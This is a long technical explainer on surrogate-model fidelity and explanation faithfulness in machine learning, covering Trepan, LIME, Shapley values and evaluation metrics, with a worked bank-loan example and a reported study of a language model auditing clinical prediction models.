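Trepan, an algorithm Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, builds a decision tree from a neural network's predictions instead of the true outcomes. It first labels every training example by running the network on it. It then searches for the test that best separates the positive predictions from the negative ones, and repeats the search on each branch.

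Ordinary tree-building programs run short of data because every question splits the examples into smaller groups. Trepan uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each question. If too few real cases reach a branch, it generates artificial ones that fit the earlier answers and uses the network to label them. It scores each branch by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those on which the tree and network still disagree, then extends the branch with the highest score. A branch that 30% of cases reach, with 80% agreement, scores 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, so Trepan extends it before one that 5% reach, with 50% agreement, which scores 0.025. In the experiments, the trees could have at most 15 questions.

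On four tasks, Craven and Shavlik compared the tree's answers with the network's (fidelity) and with the truth (accuracy).

| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Fidelity | Network's mistakes that the tree copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
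| Promoters (DNA where a cell starts reading a gene) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |

The last column can be calculated from the other three. Each task has two possible labels, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. On the heart data, the network was wrong about 15.5% of patients, the tree was wrong about 18.2%, and they disagreed on 5.9%. Both were therefore wrong on the same (15.5 + 18.2 − 5.9) / 2 = 13.9% of patients, so the tree also got wrong about nine-tenths of the patients the network misclassified.

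A surrogate is more useful for understanding a network if it copies the network's mistakes. The promoter tree reproduced only 40% of the network's mistakes, so an engineer using it to find their causes would often be studying a tree that didn't make the same mistake. *NN2Rules* (2022), which describes a later method for extracting rules, reports fidelity separately on the cases the network gets wrong, because people often want explanations for debugging. The bank could likewise measure fidelity separately on applicants whom the loan model accepted and who then defaulted.

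### Agreement, R² and root-mean-square error

Write f(xᵢ) for the model's output on case i, g(xᵢ) for the surrogate's, and n for the number of cases. For yes-or-no decisions, fidelity is the agreement rate:

agreement = (number of cases where g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / n

For scores or probabilities, exact agreement is too much to ask, and analysts measure the size of the differences instead. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is in the same units as the score:

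RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² ]

R², the coefficient of determination, compares the squared differences with how much the model's own scores vary around their mean f̄:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

An R² of 1 means that the surrogate matches the model's predictions perfectly. A surrogate that gives everyone the model's average score gets 0, and one that does worse than that gets a negative value.

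The three measures can differ widely. In both rows below, the surrogate is 10 points off the model's score for each of four applicants, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 580.

| Model's scores | Surrogate's scores | RMSE | R² | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500, 540, 600, 640 | 510, 530, 610, 630 | 10 | 0.97 | 100% |
| 570, 578, 582, 590 | 560, 588, 572, 600 | 10 | −0.92 | 50% |

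An error of 10 points hardly matters when scores are far apart and far from the cut-off, but it makes the surrogate useless for borderline applicants, who are most likely to ask for an explanation. The bank should therefore report fidelity near the cut-off as well as overall.

None of these formulas contains the true outcome. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict people's medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the real costs, the network's R² was 0.87 and the surrogate's was 0.67. A linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78, so it was the better choice for anyone who wanted a simple way to predict them. The gap between the two linear models is surprisingly large. If both were exact least-squares fits to the same cases, it could arise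 only if a linear correction would have removed most of the network's error. Other networks may well show a smaller gap. Trepan's trees, by contrast, were more accurate on all four tasks than trees that standard programs learned from the true labels.

Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, give the two comparisons different names. "Surrogate fidelity" compares the surrogate's predictions with the model's. "Performance degradation" compares their accuracy, so it could be zero even if the two make equally many mistakes about different people. For numerical outputs, the fidelity measure divides the difference between each pair of predictions by the larger of the two. If the model puts an applicant's risk of default at 1% and the surrogate puts it at 2%, the error is 50%, although the difference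 would barely affect the RMSE.

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* mixes two meanings of "surrogate" in its entry for a "Surrogacy Efficacy Score". The entry describes training a decision tree to mimic a black box, which is surrogate fidelity, and refers readers to another website for the formula. But its note on relevance describes how well "surrogate signals" track true outcomes and mentions surrogate endpoints. In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measure that stands in for the outcome that matters, such as blood pressure for heart attacks. A developer who followed the note would measure something closer to accuracy than to fidelity. The OECD states that it does not vet or endorse the tools it lists.

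*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) uses "fidelity" differently, to mean how a model's prediction changes after removing the features that an explanation ranks highest. One boosted-tree model scored about 0.62 whether the test removed 3 features or 82. This score doesn't involve a surrogate's predictions, so it isn't comparable with a 62% agreement rate between a surrogate and a model.

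### When agreeing is easy

Suppose the bank fits a new short tree and tests it on 1,000 recent applicants. The loan model refuses 100 of them. The tree refuses 80, and the model also refuses 55 of those.

| | Tree refuses | Tree accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Model accepts | 25 | 875 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The tree and the model agree on 55 + 875 = 930 applicants, so fidelity is 93%. A tree with no questions that accepted everybody would agree with the model on 900 applicants, or 90%, so the two questions add only three percentage points.

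People want refusals explained, but the tree reproduces only 55 of the model's 100 refusals. For the other 45 applicants, it outputs "accept" and so provides no reason for the refusal. Of the 80 applicants the tree refuses, the model also refuses 55, or 69%.

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for agreement that would arise by chance. If the tree refused 8% of applicants at random, both would refuse 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8% of applicants and both would accept 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8%, so they would agree on 83.6%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to 100% that the tree covers:

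κ = (0.930 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.57

The tree that accepts everybody has a kappa of 0. Kappa is a useful warning, but a loan officer would probably learn more from being told that the tree misses 45 of every 100 refusals.

The 55% figure for refusals is also less certain, because it is based on only 100 cases. Its margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, compared with about 1.6 points for the 93%, which is based on 1,000 applicants. A bank that wants to know how well its tree explains refusals should test it on many more of them, if necessary by drawing extra ones from the archive.

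### How LIME builds a local surrogate

A single short tree has to imitate the loan model for every applicant at once. LIME, which gave the only clear improvement on tabular data in Hase and Bansal's experiment, fits a new surrogate for each decision and tries to match the model only in the surrounding area. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Describe the case x as a list of ones and zeros that a person can read. For a text, each entry records whether a word is present. For a loan application, an entry could be "debts above 40% of income".
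2. Create several thousand variants by switching off random selections of the ones.
3. Convert each variant z′ back into a full input z and run the model on it to get f(z).
4. Give each variant a weight that falls with its distance from x.
5. Select at most K entries with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero.
6. Fit the coefficients of those K entries by weighted least squares and present them as the explanation.

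The explanation ξ(x) is the surrogate g, from a family G of simple models, that minimises a sum of two terms:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

The first term is the loss, which measures the mismatch between model and surrogate:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is the distance between the variant and the original case, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. If σ is 1, a variant at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.018. The surrogate can therefore be badly wrong about the distant variant with little effect on its weighted error.

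The second term, Ω, penalises complexity. For a decision tree, it could be the depth, so a slightly better fit might not justify adding another question. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for up to K non-zero coefficients and to infinity for more, which puts a fixed limit on the explanation's length.

The method needs only the model's outputs. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest using 5,000 variants took under three seconds on a laptop, so the loan model's 600 trees would pose no difficulty.

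A surrogate that matches a model's predictions, whether or not they are correct, can show that the model is getting correct answers for bad reasons. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one post gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier would have failed on posts from anywhere else, which its accuracy on the test data did not reveal.

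LIME fails when the readable description leaves out what the model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains images by hiding patches of them, and no patch is responsible for the tone. A linear surrogate will also fit badly if the model's output curves sharply near the case. LIME can report how well the surrogate fitted the variants, so the user can see when the fit is poor. The bank could print that figure next to each explanation.

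### The choice of neighbourhood

A local fidelity score means little unless the size of the neighbourhood is also reported. For example, suppose a model has one input, x, and outputs x². Between 0.9 and 1.1, the curve is almost straight. The best-fitting line has a slope of 2 and an R² of 0.999, and a user would learn that raising x raises the output. Between −1 and 1, the curve falls and then rises by the same amount, so the best-fitting line is flat, at a height of one third, with an R² of 0. A user would conclude from this line that x has no effect.

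Both lines are correct least-squares fits to the same model. Someone with x = 1 who wants to know the effect of a small change needs the first line. Neither line helps much with a change from 1 to −1, which leaves the output unchanged.

LIME's usual default makes the neighbourhood wide. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) give the default width as ¾√n for n inputs, which they consider too large to be truly local. For the loan model's forty inputs, the width is 4.7. Suppose the bank scales each input to have a standard deviation of 1. An applicant who differs from the woman by one standard deviation on twenty inputs is then at a distance of √20, or about 4.5. The formula above still gives that applicant a weight of 0.41, although most people would not call someone so different a neighbour.

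A surrogate can also fit well on average but poorly at the case it is meant to explain. The best straight line fitted to x² between 0 and 2 has an R² of 0.94, but at x = 1 it gives 1.33 instead of 1. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found that LIME systematically fails to match the model's output at the case it is explaining. LIME sometimes has a lower average error than their own methods, and their measurements indicate that this is because it doesn't have to match the model at that point.

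One remedy is to require the surrogate to match the model's prediction exactly at x, the input being explained, with at most k non-zero coefficients. The exact match is called anchoring. For example, suppose a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%. The surrogate explains the rate with two contributions, −3 percentage points for a low debt ratio and +11 for a short credit history. These add up to the rate on the applicant's offer, so the applicant can check the sum.

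Koriche and colleagues also define an explanation's relevance error as how often the model gives a different output to other cases that the explanation treats as equivalent. If an explanation cites only income and debts, and 2% of applicants who match on both get a different decision, the relevance error is 2%. This error is extremely hard to minimise directly for neural networks, but they prove that for an anchored explanation it is at most (1 + e^(−s))^k times the ordinary fidelity error, where k is the number of coefficients and a larger s means a tighter neighbourhood. With two coefficients, the factor is 4 if every possible case counts equally (s = 0) and 1.29 if s is 2. In their experiments, both of their methods had lower relevance error than LIME.

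### Surrogates that bend

Another way to improve local fidelity is to replace the single straight line with several joined segments. Shrestha and colleagues' method, HF-LIME, does this with multivariate adaptive regression splines, whose straight segments meet at points called knots. With a knot at 30% of income, for example, debts might have no effect on the score below that level and lower it steadily above it. HF-LIME also draws its variants directly from the neighbourhood, whereas LIME draws them widely and gives the distant ones less weight.

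The comparison included LEMON, an earlier method that samples in the same local way as HF-LIME but still fits a straight line. These are the errors for a neural network trained on a dataset about wine, in units of predicted probability:

| Neighbourhood width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
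| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

A straight line fits the model as well as a bent line in the smallest neighbourhood. The bends help in larger neighbourhoods, where the model can curve more. LIME's error of 0.811 is large, since a surrogate that always answered 0.5 would be off by at most 0.5.

Across five datasets and three kinds of model, LEMON's error was on average 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. Better sampling therefore accounts for a large part of the improvement, and the splines for the rest. The comparison with LIME is somewhat unfair, because Shrestha and colleagues drew the test points with the same sampler that produced the training points for HF-LIME and LEMON. This problem does not affect the comparison between HF-LIME and LEMON.

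Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, replace the line with a soft decision tree. An ordinary tree with a threshold at 40% treats debts of 39.9% and 40.1% of income as entirely different, while a soft tree moves gradually from one branch to the other. The method first fits an ordinary tree to the variants, then adjusts all its thresholds together to reduce the mismatch with the model. They report consistently higher fidelity than with the usual surrogates on several tabular datasets, although the method requires more computation. They also measure stability, meaning whether repeated runs on the same case give similar explanations. The bank would need stability as well as fidelity, because an applicant who asked twice and got two different reasons would not trust either one.

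### Gaps between groups

A surrogate can have high overall fidelity but match the model poorly for one group. Suppose 900 of the bank's 1,000 test applicants have full-time jobs and 100 do not. If the tree agrees with the model on 96% of the first group and 66% of the second, its overall fidelity is 93%.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps in four datasets, on income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. One of their measures is overall fidelity minus the lowest fidelity for any group, which would be 93 − 66 = 27 points at the bank. The largest gap arose when LIME explained a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. Overall fidelity was above 85%, but it was 21.4 points lower for one of five racial groups. Short decision trees fitted to the same network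 had a gap of 11.5 points. On the other three datasets, the trees' gaps were at most 1.5 points.

The group with the least faithful explanations can be the majority. On the income data, LIME's fidelity to the neural network differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, and the lower figure was 6.9 points below the average. These figures imply that the sex with lower fidelity made up about two-thirds of the cases.

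Gaps in fidelity matter especially when people use a surrogate to check whether a model is fair. If the loan model refuses 20% of women and 10% of men, while the tree refuses 14% and 12%, the gap between the groups is 10 points in the model but only 2 in the tree. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that this distortion always equals the difference between the groups' average errors. Here the tree's refusal rate is 6 points too low for women and 2 points too high for men, a difference of 8 points.

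Their attempts to close the gaps had mixed success. Refitting LIME with extra weight on the cases it had got wrong narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three datasets but not on the fourth. Balancing the groups in the trees' training data helped little overall. Using fewer features, which makes an explanation easier to read, tended to widen the gaps.

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues looked for causes by simulating data in which they could control one fault at a time. Gaps in fidelity between groups grew when the training data lacked part of a group's range, when an input related differently to the outcome in each group, and when the model lacked a relevant variable. The effect was stronger for neural networks than for linear models. A bank whose past borrowers include few part-time workers with high incomes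 might therefore improve its explanations more by collecting better data than by changing the explanation method.

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) extended the question to text in *Gender Bias in Explainability*. They applied six explanation methods to five language models and compared the explanations for pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". The quality of the explanations differed significantly between the sexes, even when the training data was unbiased. But they measured faithfulness, robustness and complexity, so their results do not show whether surrogates agree with models less often for one sex.

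### A blinded audit of clinical models

Researchers usually assume that a high-fidelity surrogate helps people find a model's faults. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, ran a test relevant to this assumption in November 2026. They trained eight models on data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to predict death or dependency, then made three flawed copies of each. One copy predicted too low a risk for some subgroup, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary point, such as age 69.

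The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could invent patients, send their details to a model and see the predictions, but it had no access to real patient records or to the model's workings. It audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had flaws, though its instructions named the three kinds of problem to report. In each run it wrote a surrogate and a list of problems. For comparison, an analyst fitted a surrogate to each model with a standard regression method.

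| Kind of model | Language model's R² | Analyst's R² | Runs in which the language model found the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 15 of 18 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 18 of 18 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 18 of 18 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 18 of 18 |
| All | 0.976 | 0.959 | 69 of 72 |

The language model's surrogates had higher fidelity but were longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42 for the analyst's. A doctor could not take in a surrogate of either length at a glance. Giving the language model the internal weights of two neural networks barely raised the R² of its surrogates for them, from 0.947 to 0.951.

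The results give no sign that high fidelity helped the language model find the flaws. It found 23 of the 24, including every flaw in the neural networks, which its surrogates matched worst. The one it missed was in a logistic regression, the kind of model its surrogates matched best. That flaw was the smallest of the reversals, which probably explains the miss better than fidelity does. With only one miss, the results also varied too little to reveal a benefit from fidelity. Nobody used the analyst's surrogates to look for flaws, so the study does not show whether a less exact surrogate would have led to more misses.

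Liu and Yang wrote a program to look for the flaws, and it found all 24 by querying the models directly, without building a surrogate. The program had an advantage because they knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. Still, its success shows that an auditor who knows what to look for can do without a surrogate.

A surrogate can also reach a high R² while missing a flaw that affects few patients. The subgroup flaws lowered the log-odds of a bad outcome by 1, enough to turn a risk of 50% into 27%, for as few as 6% of patients. Ignoring a shift of that size in 6% of patients adds at most 0.06 × 0.94 ≈ 0.056 to a surrogate's average squared error. If the model's log-odds had a variance of 1.5, for example, a surrogate could leave out the flaw and still reach an R² of 0.96.

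The language model also listed many problems besides the planted flaws. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of these were real but small, but 15% of the 1,089 were not in the examined model at all. The planted flaw came first on the list in 68 of the 69 runs that found it, which would help a reader with little time. But the language model also listed problems in 21 of 24 runs on the clean models, so the first item on a list still needs to be checked by querying the examined model again.

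Liu and Yang also collected 601 unexpected relationships that the language model had found in the clean models, and tested them on patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. The surrogates matched the clean models' predictions very closely, but much of what they reproduced was noise that the models had learned from the earlier patients.

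## Faithfulness: whether an explanation gives the model's actual reasons

People tend to read a high-fidelity surrogate as an account of the model's reasons. If the bank's short tree gives nearly the same answers as the 600 trees, they may naturally conclude that debts and missed payments drive the model. That conclusion depends on an assumption few people state, that two models with the same predictions must reach them in the same way.

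### Two features that always coincide

Suppose the bank has always required a guarantor from borrowers under 21 and never from anyone else, so the people under 21 in its data are the same people who have a guarantor. Suppose a simple model refuses everyone under 21 and accepts everyone else. An analyst could fit a surrogate that refuses everyone with a guarantor and accepts everyone else. The surrogate and the model agree on every applicant in the data, so fidelity is 100%, but the model does not use the guarantor field.

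If a 20-year-old believed the surrogate, she might apply again without a guarantor, and the model would refuse her again. A regulator relying on the same explanation would not learn that the model refuses people because of their age.

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove the general point with a model that outputs 1 whenever a feature x₂ is at least zero. If another feature, x₁, always equals x₂ in the data, a surrogate that tests x₁ instead of x₂ has perfect fidelity. A surrogate can also leave out a forbidden feature, such as race, and still have high fidelity if a readable model can reconstruct that feature closely enough from permitted ones, such as postcode.

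In their experiment, law students saw either the biased bail model itself or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
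| Explanation with past jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Only 41 students took part, about ten per row, so the percentages are rough. Still, explanations that differed by less than two points in fidelity led students to opposite verdicts on the same model. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently had little effect.

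The same error can make a model look worse than it is. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model, with race as one of the inputs, to the scores of COMPAS, an American tool for predicting re-arrest, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, in a way that a linear model cannot reproduce. COMPAS is proprietary, so outsiders cannot settle the question by inspecting the model.

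### When describing behaviour is enough

The surrogate still correctly describes what happens to real applicants, since the model refuses everyone who has a guarantor. The bank can use the guarantor tree to forecast how many of next month's applicants the model will refuse, and the number will be right. There is nothing wrong with such surrogates if they are called "summaries of predictions", as Rudin suggests.

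This reply holds only while the two features go together and nobody tries to change anything. If the bank starts to require guarantors for everyone under 25, the surrogate will refuse 23-year-olds whom the model accepts. The surrogate also does not help an applicant who wants to know what to do differently, because she will change one feature without the other. Nor is it any use for finding out about the model itself, such as whether the model uses age.

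*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) similarly distinguishes explanations that are true to the model from those that are true to the data. A refused borrower needs an explanation that is true to the model, since that model decides the next application. A biologist who trains a model to find genes that affect the response to a cancer drug may not care which of several correlated genes the model used. An explanation that is true to the data is more useful here because all of those genes deserve a follow-up experiment.

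The bank could quickly show that the guarantor tree doesn't give the model's actual reasons by running both on invented applicants, such as 20-year-olds without guarantors. The tree and the model would disagree on every one. Fidelity is therefore better evidence about reasons when analysts measure it on cases where the usual correlations don't hold, although such cases have their own problems.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

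Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the hidden premise the "model assumption" and find it behind much of the research on faithfulness. They want researchers to keep faithfulness strictly separate from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for a judge, who will rely on it because it sounds right.

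They also argue that an explanation can help people without being faithful. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, even though the highlighted items played no part in producing the answers. Similarly, if loan officers catch more errors with the short tree than without it, the bank knows that the tree is useful but not whether it is faithful.

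For the same reason, they would exclude human ratings and human-written "correct" explanations from any test of faithfulness. People know what a sensible model should do but not what this one did, and a model's mistakes need faithful explanations as much as its successes do.

They are also suspicious of models that developers describe as inherently interpretable, which puts them at odds with Rudin. Rudin has a strong case when the model is a short tree, because the questions on an applicant's path are the whole computation. Their warning applies more strongly to attention, a mechanism in neural networks that gives each word a weight. Many researchers treated these weights as the model's reasons until experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

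Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect perfect faithfulness from any explanation of a complex model, because an explanation that is simpler than the model must lose something. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks or regions of the input. The bank's tree might give the model's actual reasons for applicants with very high debts but not for people who have just changed jobs.

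### Tests of faithfulness

Researchers have no list of a model's true reasons to compare an explanation with, so they test for consequences that should follow if the explanation were right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions, and that their results can vary between tasks and models.

The simplest test deletes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and reruns the model. If the output barely changes, those inputs did not drive it. A companion test keeps only the top-ranked inputs, which should leave the output roughly unchanged. The model needs a value in every field, so the tester must replace each deleted input with another value. Using zeros would repeat the mistake that the bank's cleaning code made with the woman's employment.

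Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses many different changes to the inputs. The explanation here is a list of attributions φ, one score per input. For a change u, the attributions imply that the output should fall by u·φ, which is each change multiplied by its attribution and added up. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the implied fall and the real one, so lower is better:

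infidelity = average over u of [ u·φ − (f(x) − f(x − u)) ]²

Deleting features can also produce cases unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues' ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deletes the top-ranked features from the training data as well and trains a new model. A sharp drop in accuracy is taken as a sign that the features mattered. But this tests the new model, not the original. An analyst who deleted age from the bank's data and retrained would get an equally accurate model that used guarantors instead, and might wrongly conclude that age had not mattered to the original model.

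In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different check, which replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers. An explanation that stays the same afterwards cannot depend on anything the network learned. Some popular methods for highlighting parts of images failed this test. Passing it is only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, since the explanation can change and still be wrong both before and after the replacement.

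Researchers can also check explanations against a known answer by building a model or dataset with reasons they chose themselves. Stefanowski describes Guidotti's experiments, in which methods that explain decisions with rules missed some of the relevant features as the number of features grew, and methods that score features overlooked relevant ones or gave them the wrong weight. This is the strongest evidence available for cases where researchers chose the reasons, but it is less certain to apply to a model of 600 trees trained on data from real borrowers.

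### One output, several correct scores

The tests can disagree even about a model simple enough to work out by hand. For example, if f = a × b and both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Deleting an input means replacing it with a baseline of 0. Deleting a gives 0 × 1 = 0, which removes the whole output, so a gets a deletion score of 1. So does b, and the scores add up to 2 even though the output was only 1. Keeping only a gives 1 × 0 = 0, so a scores 0 on that test.

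Shapley values divide the output so that the shares add up correctly. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to split the winnings of a team among its players. The inputs join one at a time, in every possible order, and each input's value is the average amount that it adds on joining:

φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of inputs, R runs over all M! orders, S is the set of inputs that joined before i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. Whichever of a and b joins first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each gets an average of one half over the two orders. The loan model's forty inputs have about 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible orders, so SHAP, the usual software, samples them or uses shortcuts that depend on the structure of the trees.

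Now let a stand for a missed payment, b for a short employment history, and 1 for a refusal. Under f = a × b, the bank refuses only applicants who have both problems. A stricter bank refuses anyone who has either, which is f = a + b − ab. An applicant with both problems gets these scores:

| Rule | Score from deleting one input | Score from keeping only one input | Shapley value of each input |
|---|---|---|---|
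| Refuse if both problems are present | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Refuse if either problem is present | 0 | 1 | ½ |

The deletion score measures whether an input was necessary for the refusal, and the keeping score measures whether it was sufficient. The Shapley value divides responsibility for the refusal fairly among the inputs. It is the same under both rules, so an applicant who learns only that each problem accounted for half of her refusal cannot tell whether fixing one of them would get her the loan.

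For f = a × b, either set of scores can have the lower infidelity, depending on which input changes the tester chooses. Suppose both inputs start at 1. If a alone falls by 0.2, the output falls by 0.2, which matches attributions of 1 and 1, while ½ and ½ imply a fall of 0.1. If both inputs fall to zero, the output falls by 1, which matches ½ and ½, while 1 and 1 imply a fall of 2. Because the choice of changes is part of the definition of infidelity, a score reported without them is incomplete.

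### What to assume about an absent input

Shapley values are also ambiguous, because v(S) requires the model's output when only some of the inputs are known. The marginal version fills in the missing inputs with values from randomly chosen people in the data. The conditional version takes those values only from people who match the known inputs.

The marginal and conditional versions can give very different results, as the guarantor case shows. Suppose 10% of applicants are under 21 and the model refuses them, so its average output is 0.1. For a 20-year-old with a guarantor it outputs 1, which leaves 0.9 to explain. In the marginal version, age gets all 0.9 and the guarantor gets 0, since changing the guarantor field never changes the output. In the conditional version, knowing that the applicant has a guarantor predicts refusal as well as knowing their age does, because everyone with a guarantor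 is under 21. Age and guarantor each get 0.45, so half the credit goes to a field the model does not use.

The marginal version looks clearly better for the applicant, but computing it requires running the model on 20-year-olds without guarantors. The data contain no such people, and a complex model's outputs for them may be arbitrary. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes that the two versions agree when features are uncorrelated and recommends the marginal one for explaining a model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still described the choice as controversial.

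Chen, Janizek and colleagues compared the two on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, then set the top features one by one to their average value. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. This was almost certain in advance because the model was a logistic regression, where a feature's marginal value is its weight times its distance from the average. Setting the feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly that amount.

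In their gene experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. They also suggest using the conditional version to look for hidden bias, since it can give credit to a sensitive feature that developers left out of a model if other inputs stand in for it.

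### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, someone should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from it. In September 2026, Selbæk and Hammer turned this into a test in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. From each explanation they take one curve per feature, showing how much each value raises or lowers the prediction. To predict a new case, they read one number off each curve and add them all to a constant. For the loan model, adding −35 for the woman's debts and −20 for her employment to an average score of 600 would give 545, compared with the real score of 540.

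They fit only the constant, so a clever fitting procedure cannot make up for a poor explanation. The final score is the R² between the rebuilt predictions and the model's own predictions on unseen cases.

Selbæk and Hammer compared four methods. Partial dependence sets a feature to the same value for everyone and averages the model's predictions. Accumulated local effects, or ALE, adds up small changes in the prediction among people who already have similar values of the feature, which avoids unrealistic combinations of feature values. SHAP and LIME give separate attributions for each person, so Selbæk and Hammer sorted people into 20 bins by the feature's value and averaged the attributions in each bin.

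The study covered 13 real datasets and nine synthetic designs. On each, they trained models from four families: random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. These are the average R² values on the real data:

| Method | Intact explanation | Shuffled explanation | Intact, with refitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
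| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

For the shuffled column, they kept the heights of each curve but assigned them to the wrong feature values. Every score fell below zero, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone, so the test does respond to the explanation's content. The last column shows the scores after each curve was stretched or shrunk to fit. LIME's score improved most because its curves were too flat.

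SHAP's lead depends on correlations between features. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible summary that treats each feature separately. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average. On the real data, where features are correlated, SHAP was ahead on 12 of the 13 datasets, and its average lead across all 13 was 0.096.

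To check whether the binning, rather than the attributions, had helped SHAP, they put the model's own predictions through the same bins without any explanation. With refitted weights, this control reached 0.781, below SHAP, ALE and partial dependence but above LIME's 0.762. On this measure, LIME's curves did worse than no explanation.

They then tested the metrics that other researchers use to judge explanations. They damaged explanations by adding noise or shuffling, and counted how often each metric scored the intact version higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

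| Metric | What it measures | Right with mild noise | Right with shuffling | Average over all damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether attributions match output changes when random sets of inputs are deleted | 94.0% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Rebuilt predictor | R² against the model | 93.2% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Max-sensitivity | How much the explanation shifts when the inputs change slightly | 95.7% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
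| Infidelity | Gap between implied and real output changes | 75.7% | 34.7% | 73.8% |
| Sparseness | Concentration of the attributions on a few features | 36.8% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Complexity | Spread of the attributions over many features | 34.1% | 28.3% | 32.4% |

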